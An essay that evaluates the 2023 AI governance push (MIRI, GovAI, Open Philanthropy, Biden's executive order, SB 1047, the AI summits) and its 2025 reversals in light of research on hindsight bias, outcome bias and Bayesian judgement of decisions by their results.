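# Judging the 2023 AI Governance Strategy by Its Results and by What Was Known at the Time

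## The policy work of 2023 and its reversal in January 2025

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, standards and institutions under which companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Some people in the field worry mainly about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Until late 2022, this group had few policy jobs open to it and spent most of its time on research. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and governments took an interest. Over the next two years, many people in this group, and the organisations that fund and advise them, committed money, staff and their reputations to government policy.

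The advocates behind the 2023 AI governance strategy won a good deal that year, most visibly an executive order on AI from President Biden. By the end of February 2025, Biden's successor had revoked that order, California's governor had vetoed the most ambitious state bill, and the international summits on AI safety had shifted towards investment and growth. The advocates had lost much of their bet, but people who know the field well still disagree over whether it was a bad one, and the losses alone do not show that it was.

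### Who moved towards policy, and how far

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed course most sharply. The nonprofit, founded in 2000, had spent most of the previous decade on technical alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Bourgon (2024), announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. By that spring MIRI had settled on this order, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives "broad public communication and policy change" as the "new top priority".

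MIRI's leaders turned to policy because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had reacted to warnings about extinction better than they expected. Bourgon pointed to the readership of an article in *TIME* by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, to a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse.

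A dissenting note from inside MIRI, published in the same update, argued that research was still the institute's real advantage, and that over the next one to three years, persuading decision makers at AI companies would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation. A commenter on the post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and that its only effect would be to put people off technical work.

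Career advice shifted later, in August 2024, when 80,000 Hours published *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024). The organisation, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths and technical safety research down to second. It argued that jobs in the area were multiplying, that governments looked readier to act than they had a few years before, and that industry had begun to push back against regulation, so advocates might need more support. It also argued that a technical breakthrough would not be enough by itself, because somebody would still have to make sure that every developer used it. It added that technical research would remain the best option for many people. The announcement came in the week that California's legislature passed its AI safety bill, about ten weeks before the presidential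 election.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit based in Britain, had worked on AI governance since 2016, so it grew without needing to change direction. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), its three-month fellowships took 12 people in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. It lent staff to the British government department that was setting up a safety institute and a summit, and it planned to hire its first one or two policy researchers in Washington.

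The funding is harder to interpret. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which directs the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its leaders did turn towards policy. Its newsletter reported that in 2023 Holden Karnofsky, one of its two chief executives, took three months' leave to work on safety standards that might stop companies from deploying dangerous systems, and that the officer in charge of governance grants circulated twelve tentative policy ideas. Karnofsky then left the post to work on AI risk full-time. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023) records a $3 million grant to GovAI that May. But in its review of the year, Open Philanthropy described the 2023 expansion of its work on catastrophic risks as "more about staffing than funding". Grants in that area had not yet risen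 much, though it planned to roughly double them over the next few years if it found good enough opportunities.

Meanwhile, grants for technical research seem to have shrunk, though estimates differ on how much. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on an October 2024 review of the grant database, gives $62.1 million for 2022, $43.4 million for 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for 2024. The analyst sorted grants mostly by name and left out evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it is). *New roles on my team*, a grantmaker's recruiting post for the organisation's technical team, puts the whole technical total at only about $25 million for one year and a similar sum for the part of the next year that had passed. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gives roughly $50 million in commitments for 2024. About half of that sum seems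 to have gone to benchmarks, which measure capabilities.

Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, judged in that review that technical spending had been too slow. He attributed this to trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and did not mention a decision to fund policy instead. So there is good evidence that staff time, stated priorities and career advice moved towards policy, but only weak evidence that policy grants replaced technical ones. A fall in recorded technical grants is not enough to show that the policy push took resources from research.

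*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the main funders' total spending on AI safety work of every kind at about $111 million in 2024. The British government had announced £100 million for a single AI taskforce the year before. Such a small field had an obvious reason to try to help direct public money on that scale.

"The 2023 strategy" is a loose name for work that no single body planned. MIRI wanted a halt to frontier development, while GovAI was writing memos for officials who were still unsure what they wanted. Open Philanthropy reported that its own staff and grantees disagreed profoundly about how likely catastrophe was and what form it might take. Some of this work shared a funder, since Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of both GovAI and 80,000 Hours. But the officials who made the policies had their own aims, and much of their policy concerned discrimination,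 jobs or public services. A judgement on MIRI's choice in January 2024 therefore does not apply to a White House decision of October 2023, or to a graduate's choice to take a job in Brussels.

### What the policies were meant to do

A policy bet here means a commitment of money, staff or reputation to one policy route. The six that matter most differed a good deal in legal form, and so in how easily an opponent could undo them.

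The companies' voluntary commitments were the easiest measures to obtain. In July 2023 leading AI developers promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Breaking the promises carried no penalty, but they came quickly and needed no vote in Congress. Ben Buchanan, then the White House adviser on AI, has said that the G7 countries based their code of conduct for AI developers largely on these commitments (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). That code, issued later in 2023, asked developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity.

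Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it consisted of instructions to federal agencies. The part that mattered most to people worried about catastrophe required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a training run is a rough measure of how capable the finished model will be. A rule based on that total is practical because a company can work out whether it applies before training starts, long before anyone knows what the model can do. The requirement gave officials information but no power to stop a release.

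Governments also needed people who could make sense of such information, so they set up safety institutes. Britain moved first, with the £100 million taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. The United States launched its own institute (AISI) in November 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both were meant to test advanced models and build technical expertise within government, but neither was a regulator. Japan, Canada and South Korea followed with plans of their own, and in the autumn of 2024 the American government announced an international network of institutes.

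Britain's other contribution was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to GovAI, representatives of 28 countries discussed risks ranging from misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The organisers wanted governments to agree that the severe risks deserved attention at all, and to keep meeting. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024.

In the European Union, the strategy relied on legislation. Work on the AI Act began before ChatGPT's release, and the law was meant to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022 France proposed extending it to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build products on. This would put duties on the model's developer, who knows most about it, rather than leaving them all to the firms downstream. By late 2023, however, France was arguing for self-regulation,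 together with Germany and Italy. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the start-up Mistral, warned that heavy compliance costs could put the company out of business. The Act became law in 2024 with some form of the rules for general-purpose models.

The last of the six, California's Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm before deployment, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a state law there could have had much of the effect of a national one. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement on extinction, worked on the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024.

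### From the veto to the Paris summit

Interest in AI safety policy had begun to fall before any election. Looking back on 2024, Berger saw less appetite for it than in 2023, and an opposing lobby that was better organised and more outspoken than he had predicted. The Senate forums that had encouraged MIRI led to no significant AI legislation that year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. This was a defeat rather than a reversal, if "reversal" means formally undoing a policy or replacing it with one that has an opposing aim, because the bill had not become law. The distinction matters when counting losses, because someone planning in 2023 would have had to estimate the chance that a bill would fail separately from the chance that a successor would cancel an order.

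Anton Leicht, a policy researcher sympathetic to the safety movement's aims, published *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* in early December, after Donald Trump's election but before he took office. Leicht (2024) was already writing about the policy window of 2022 in the past tense. He thought the 2023 order was in danger, along with the American institute's power. The EU's rules stood but were unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Britain was the exception, since a new Labour government had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments. Leicht criticized how the movement's advocates had pursued those aims, but he counted the safety institutes as their clearest success. His assessment is useful partly because he made it seven weeks before the order was revoked.

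Trump revoked the 2023 AI order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) later gave Congress formal notice. The new order cancelled 78 Biden-era orders and actions in all, beginning with those on diversity and equity, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Executive Order* (2025).

One signature was enough for the reversal because the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute and relied on executive orders, as the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) explains. An order needs no majority in Congress, so Biden could issue one within a year of ChatGPT's release and Trump could cancel it on his first day in office.

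Revoking the 2023 order had a limited practical effect. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported that the order had mostly set off a sprint of studies across government agencies, which the agencies had largely finished. The main requirement still in force, that developers share details of their most powerful models before release, ended with the revocation. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that called for an action plan within 180 days. It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and suspend whatever stood in the way of American AI leadership. According to the head of one advocacy group, the agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies by then. The 2023 order lost its legal force on the first day, but the fate of the guidance and staff it left behind depended on a review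 that had only just begun.

The third loss came in February, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on economic opportunity, and it closed with twelve-figure investment announcements. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech. The United States declined to sign the closing statement, as did Britain, which had hosted the first safety summit some fifteen months earlier. Britain's AI Safety Institute later renamed itself the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work.

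The US election of November 2024 explains only part of this change. Kraus points out that France had begun planning its summit, and had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models, well before Trump won. Mistral and the prospect of a French AI industry explain France's turn against those rules better than anything in Washington does. The revocation, however, did depend on who won the election, and Trump had promised it during the campaign.

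Several of the 2023 policy efforts were still in place at the end of February 2025. The EU's AI Act was law, but its duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, and officials were still drafting the detailed rules. The British institute had been renamed but continued its testing work. The American institute still existed, but the new president had revoked the order that gave it much of its purpose. Nobody had formally withdrawn the promises companies made in July 2023, but the administration that obtained them had left office.

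### A good decision and a good result

Suppose a traveller needs forty minutes to reach the airport and allows two hours, but misses her flight because an accident closes the motorway. Her neighbour leaves home only thirty-five minutes before the gate closes and catches his flight because the airline has delayed it. He got the better result, but hardly anyone would say he made the better decision.

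A result is good if it serves the chooser's aims, while a good decision is one at least as good as any other option open at the time, judged by the evidence then available. The two go together often enough that people use one as a guide to the other. A traveller who leaves early will catch more planes over many trips, for example, but can still miss one on a particular trip. A strategic error, in the sense that matters for the 2023 strategy, is a bad decision, which means choosing something worse than a known alternative, given what the chooser knew or could have found out.

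The revocation of the 2023 order is a fact about the result of one policy on one date. To call the pursuit of the order an error, a critic needs to show that, as of October 2023, the same staff and money had a better use, and that people could foresee either a high enough probability of revocation or too little benefit before it came. Bourgon told readers in January 2024 that the policy route would very probably fail and that MIRI was taking it anyway, for want of anything better. A loss is roughly what that forecast implied. Whether MIRI's alternatives really were worse remains an open question, and the events of January 2025 provide very little evidence about it.

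## How knowing the result distorts judgement of a decision

Anyone who judges the 2023 order today knows how it ended. That knowledge can distort their judgement in two ways, which psychologists study separately. Hindsight bias makes people believe that what happened was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know the odds the decision maker faced and the result gives no further information about the quality of the choice. Someone who looks up the true odds has corrected for hindsight bias but may still show outcome bias.

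### Hindsight bias

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised a standard way to measure hindsight bias. He looked back on the research that followed in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the probability of each of these four endings without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that stated one of the endings as fact. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four were told something false. Fischhoff could therefore measure the effect of believing in an ending, whether or not the facts in the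 passage pointed towards it.

He ran six experiments of this kind, and in all 24 comparisons they allowed, students who had read that an ending occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had not. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Reading the ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won thought it mattered a good deal that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly mattered.

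Two follow-up experiments used tasks closer to the one facing a critic of the 2023 strategy. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. He then asked another class to guess what uninformed students had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who did not. Someone who says that any competent person in 2023 would have seen the revocation coming is also guessing what people would have thought without knowing the ending.

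People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this with President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, students estimated the probability of 15 possible results per visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

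About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, students remembered a 30% forecast as about 65% if they believed the event had happened, and as about 26% if they believed it had not. The downward shift could have been due to chance. A revocation is an event that happened, so it is the kind of event for which people misremember their forecasts most.

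Fischhoff and Beyth thought that misremembering forecasts would make it harder to learn from experience. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, it happens, and she later remembers having said 50%. She may decide to prepare for any event with at least a 50% chance, which would leave her unprepared the next time an event she gives a 30% chance happens. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has applied the study to intelligence analysts, remarking that they rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

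The effect is modest across the whole literature. Researchers usually report its size as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know a result rate it as more probable than the average person who doesn't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, found an effect of roughly the same size and called it small. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so 0.39 may be somewhat too high for a judgement about a presidential order.

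Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues reran the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know, and found an effect of 0.60 among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues reran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians in *Hindsight Bias* (2025) and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication atlas entry, lists another failure from 2024, which may come from the same Brazilian sample. The bias probably exists, since many other studies have found it, but nobody can assume that a particular group has it to a particular degree.

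Hindsight bias also has parts that can occur separately. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) distinguish inevitability, the belief that an event was bound to happen, from foreseeability, the belief that one could have predicted it. A critic can hold either belief about the revocation without the other. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, a 2021 study, participants' memories of their expectations moved towards the result, as the theory predicts. But their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable the result was fell once they knew it, so people can evidently misremember a forecast and still find the event surprising.

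Politics and disappointment may matter too. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol found more hindsight bias about the 2020 American election among Republicans, whom Biden's victory disappointed, than among Democrats (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden’s win*). One proposed reason is that a loss hurts less if it seems to have been inevitable. If so, the advocates who had worked for the order would be among the people most likely to exaggerate how predictable its revocation was. The evidence on emotion is mixed, though, since Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral results than for good or bad ones.

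### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether a result would sway people who had been told the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but "8% of the people who have this operation die from the operation itself". His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants were reminded to judge the thinking behind the decision, then rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

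In the first of Baron and Hershey's five studies, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical cases. They gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded than when they failed. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account, seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

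The next three studies tested possible explanations for the bias. One was that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. When 41 people rated the arguments as well as the decisions, this pattern appeared for surgery that a physician had chosen, but not for surgery that the patient had chosen or for diagnostic tests, so attention can explain only part of the bias. Another possible explanation was that participants suspected a physician knew more than the description said. Baron and Hershey therefore switched to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even counted the results of gambles that nobody took, rating a man who accepted the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it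 would have paid off.

In a fourth study, again about medicine, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician had no information they lacked and did not perform the operation. They counted ratings only from participants who said that the result should not affect their ratings. These participants still rated decisions lower after a failure and predicted that the physician would be less competent in future, though the differences were small, about three points on each scale.

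The last study most clearly shows how the bias can reward the worse decision. In it, 111 students on a course about decision making each imagined another student choosing a deck of cards twice on behalf of both of them. Each time, a card was drawn from the chosen deck, and both students won $20 if it was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense if the first card was black, but a red card was some evidence that the mystery deck held plenty of red cards, and so a reason to stay with it. Participants nevertheless preferred the student who switched after a red card and won again. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two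 losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The first study behind this famous finding had only 20 students, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They used only the heart case, and each participant saw only one ending, as people usually do in life. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, both well above the figures for the same case in 1988.

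Part of the increase may come from the design, because Baron and Hershey's students rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The new study also used only one story, so it does not show that the effect is this large in other cases. The patient's death lowered participants' ratings of the decision, but on average they still rated it as correct.

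Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the result *should* count, and most participants thought it should. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people leaned towards no. Even those 44 rated the decision higher after a success. So the bias takes two forms that call for different replies. Some people think the result shouldn't count but are swayed by it anyway, while others openly think decisions should be judged by their results.

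Their other additions concerned responsibility and norms. Participants held the decision maker more responsible for a success than for a failure, which surprised the researchers, since people often blame more readily than they praise. When the operation succeeded, participants were also more likely to think that most people would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, that belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias. Similarly, in arguments about strategy, a failed plan comes to look like one few sensible people would have chosen.

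A bad result hurt ratings of the physician's decision more than ratings of the patient's. If that pattern extends beyond medicine, people who choose on behalf of others, as funders and policy advocates do, should expect to be judged more harshly when they fail. But neither study included a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it is impossible to say how much a bad result lowered the ratings and how much a good one raised them.

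### Professionals who see results every week

Professional sports coaches have a great deal at stake, unlike students and online volunteers, and they see the results of their choices every few days. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) found that American football coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow.

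The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* studies basketball coaches, using the starting line-up as its measure of strategy. A coach who loses by 30 points has learned something about his team, and changing the line-up may be wise. But a team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so the two results give a coach nearly the same information. If coaches responded only to information, they would change their line-ups about equally often after either result, but they made more changes after narrow losses than after narrow wins. They also made more changes after losses they should have expected, and after losses due to factors outside the team's control.

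Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that the study covered over 20,000 games and found a 17% difference in line-up changes between narrow wins and narrow losses. According to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. The economists also found that coaches made the opposite mistake, leaving things alone after narrow wins in games they should have won easily. Meier, Flepp and Franck later confirmed the difference in line-up changes in *Replication*.

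This evidence is stronger than the laboratory work in that experienced people were making real choices with real consequences, but weaker in that nobody can see why a coach changed the line-up. He may know that a one-point loss means little and change it anyway because the owner and the fans expect him to respond. In that case, the owner and the fans would have the outcome bias, and the coach would be protecting his job from it. Heads of nonprofits answer to funders and boards, so they could face the same pressure after a public defeat.

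People can judge forecasters this way too. Before the 2016 presidential election, the statistician Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning. When she lost, some people accused him and other poll analysts of ignorance or bias. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* treats this reaction as a likely case of outcome bias. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, candidates with a 71% chance will lose about 29% of the time, so one defeat is little evidence of whether 71% was right.

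### What reduces the biases

Hindsight bias is hard to reduce. Fischhoff's review concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that did not. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants did a task and then recalled how confident they had been beforehand. Their memories shifted towards their actual performance, and training them to judge their own abilities better made no significant difference to this shift.

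Fischhoff is more hopeful about helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time, though he says only that it might work. He suggested in 1975 that people who know an ending may reason backwards from it, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never notices the wrong turnings. One way to try to counter this is to have them work out in detail how the opposite result could have come about, which would force them to consider some of the possibilities they missed.

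The wording of the question also seems to matter. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had the same people judge a scenario several times. After being asked to judge with hindsight, people gave lower probabilities when asked to judge with foresight. Knowing the result had not permanently fixed their answers, which is more encouraging than what Fischhoff found when he asked students to ignore the ending.

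Writing down a prediction beforehand does not by itself protect memory of it from hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth compared students who had estimated in advance how likely various outcomes of Nixon's trips were with students who only tried to reconstruct afterwards what they would have said. The bias was about as common in both groups. More recently, Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. Some had preregistered their studies, meaning they had filed their hypotheses or plans before seeing the data. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that preregistration had practically no relation to the answers, with a correlation of −0.01.

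That study measured how researchers felt about their results but could not compare those feelings with what they had expected beforehand. It does not show that records are useless. A dated forecast lets anyone check what a person predicted, whatever that person now remembers, but somebody has to go back and read it. For example, a reader can look up MIRI's gloomy forecast of January 2024 instead of relying on anyone's memory of how hopeful MIRI was.

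The natural remedy for outcome bias is to hold people accountable for how they decided instead of how things turned out. The evidence for this from these experiments is indirect. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, which found that outcome bias shrank when people had to consider a decision maker's intentions before giving a rating. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a failed decision from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. In their first study, when the same students rated both the successful and the failed version of a case, they gave the two equal marks in 46% of pairs. This suggests that a simpler method, comparing a failed decision with a version that succeeded, helps people to be consistent, although the study was not designed to test this.

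### How each bias would look in a verdict on the 2023 order

Nobody appears to have measured either bias in judgements of AI policy. The experiments show what to look for in a verdict on the 2023 order, but they cannot show that any particular critic is biased.

Suppose a funder helped pay for work on the order. In October 2023 she wrote in a memo that there was a 40% chance that a new president would revoke it by the end of January 2025, and that the work was worth funding at those odds. (The 40% is made up for this example.) In the spring of 2025 she tells her board that revocation was always more likely than not and that she should have known it. This is hindsight bias, and a shift of 11 points, about the average in Fischhoff's first experiments, is enough to raise her estimate from 40% to 51%. To correct for it, the board can go back to the memo and discuss whether 40% was a reasonable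 estimate given the evidence available in 2023.

Suppose one of the board members has read the memo and accepts the 40%. He also accepts her estimate of what the order would achieve if it lasted, and has no complaint about the alternatives she considered. He still calls the grant a blunder because Trump revoked the order. Another memo wouldn't help, since he already has the right number. The board could ask him what he would have said about the same grant, made for the same reasons, if Trump had lost the election and the order had survived. If he would have called it a shrewd investment, he is judging the grant by the election result.

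## When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

The board member had read the funder's memo, so he knew her reasons for the grant and the odds she had worked with. Most critics of the 2023 strategy have never seen such a memo and were not present when funders and advocates chose to work on an executive order, so they have to guess how much those people knew about the risks. These critics have some reason to consider the result, because careless decisions tend to fail more often than careful ones.

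In the 1988 paper that demonstrated outcome bias, Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. They distinguished between what only the decision maker knows, what only the judge knows, and what both know. A result cannot directly make a decision better or worse, since the decision maker did not know it when choosing, but it can be a clue to what the decision maker did know. Someone who doesn't know the odds a surgeon faced may reasonably guess that they were worse if the patient died than if the patient recovered. Baron and Hershey thought results were especially useful when the judge has little other information, or when decision makers want to mislead people about what they knew. They designed their own experiments to rule out this kind of inference.

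Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised other research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. He added that researchers could study how people judge by results without settling whether this is a bias.

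A failure makes it more probable that a decision was poor, but does not prove it, because good decisions fail too. How much more probable depends on how often good decisions fail. Similarly, wet grass is evidence of rain, but weaker evidence if a sprinkler often runs.

### How far a failure should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false.

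Write S for "the strategist is sound", N for "the strategist is poor" and F for "the bet failed". P(F | S) then means the probability that a bet fails given that the strategist is sound, and the rule is:

P(S | F) / P(N | F) = [P(F | S) / P(F | N)] × [P(S) / P(N)]

In a made-up example, a judge thinks a strategist is equally likely to be sound or poor. Sound strategists' bets fail 50% of the time, and poor strategists' bets fail 70% of the time. The odds that the strategist is sound start at 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 50/70, or 5/7, so after one failure the odds are 5 to 7. The probability that the strategist is sound falls from 50% to 5/12, or about 42%.

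If the strategist makes five independent bets and all of them fail, the judge multiplies the odds by 5/7 five times. The odds drop to about 0.19 to 1, a probability of about 16%. A run of separate failures is therefore strong evidence even when each one is weak.

The calculation changes if a single event, such as an election, decides all five bets. Once the judge knows that the first bet failed, she knows that the other four failed too, whether the strategist is sound or poor. Those four failures each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at about 42%. A critic who lists the revoked executive order, the vetoed California bill and the Paris summit as three failures therefore has to show how far their causes were separate. The critic could also object that a sound strategist would not have made every bet depend on one election, but that objection would be equally valid if the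 election had gone the other way.

How strongly a bad result counts against a decision also depends on how much more often bad decisions fail than good ones. In *Hindsight Evidence*, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin imagines 100 good decisions, of which 25 turn out badly, and 100 bad decisions, of which 75 do. In her example, a single bad result raises the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%. But the difference in failure rates is small for long shots, which nearly always fail whoever attempts them. If sound strategists lose such bets 90% of the time and poor ones 95%, one failure lowers the probability that a strategist is sound only from 50% to about 49%. MIRI's own chief executive described its policy work as a long shot, so its failure would be very weak evidence about the quality of his judgement.

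Nobody seems to have measured how often sound and poor strategists fail in AI policy, so a critic cannot justify a specific number for how much the revocation should count. The arithmetic is still useful for checking an argument, because anyone who thinks one lost bet proves incompetence must believe that competent people hardly ever lose such bets.

### What a result cannot settle

Courts often judge decisions after the fact, and they disagree about how to treat the results. Wittlin describes *Sherrod v. Berry*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1988. A police officer had shot dead a driver who reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The majority held that the jury should not hear that the search found no weapon, because the officer had not known this when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this evidence might help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether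 to believe the officer's account. Wittlin argues that courts should consider such evidence more often than they do.

She also explains when it isn't useful. A divorced father who is looking after his children's money takes half of it to a casino and bets it all on black at roulette. Everyone knows he had a 52.6% chance of losing. A court still has to decide whether a prudent trustee would take that chance, and knowing where the ball landed doesn't help it decide. The same is true of weighing costs against benefits. Wittlin gives the example of a $1,000,000 treatment with a 25% chance of saving a patient's life and a $50,000 treatment with a 15% chance. Whether a particular patient lives or dies has no bearing on which is better value.

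A result is therefore evidence about facts, such as how large a risk was or what someone knew about it, but not about how large a risk people ought to accept. If a critic and a funder agree on the odds of revocation and on what the order would have achieved, but the critic thinks the gamble was reckless, they disagree about how much risk was acceptable, and the critic has to argue for a stricter standard.

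### Learning from a result when the evidence is on the table

Some philosophers think results can be informative even to a judge who has all the decision maker's evidence. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden points out that people are often unsure what a body of evidence supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the person then develops cancer, the analyst should become much more confident that the first version is correct. The analyst has then learned something about how to interpret the original data.

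In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman applies a similar argument to policy disputes, where people whose predictions failed often insist that the predictions were reasonable at the time. He thinks they may be right, but that the failure is some evidence against them. He argues that if an excellent lawyer has read the same documents as you and thinks a ruling is legal, you should become more confident that it is. Perfect reasoning would deserve at least as much trust. So an event is more probable if good reasoning from the evidence would have led people to expect it. By Bayes' rule, when the event happens, it becomes more probable that good reasoning would have led people to expect it.

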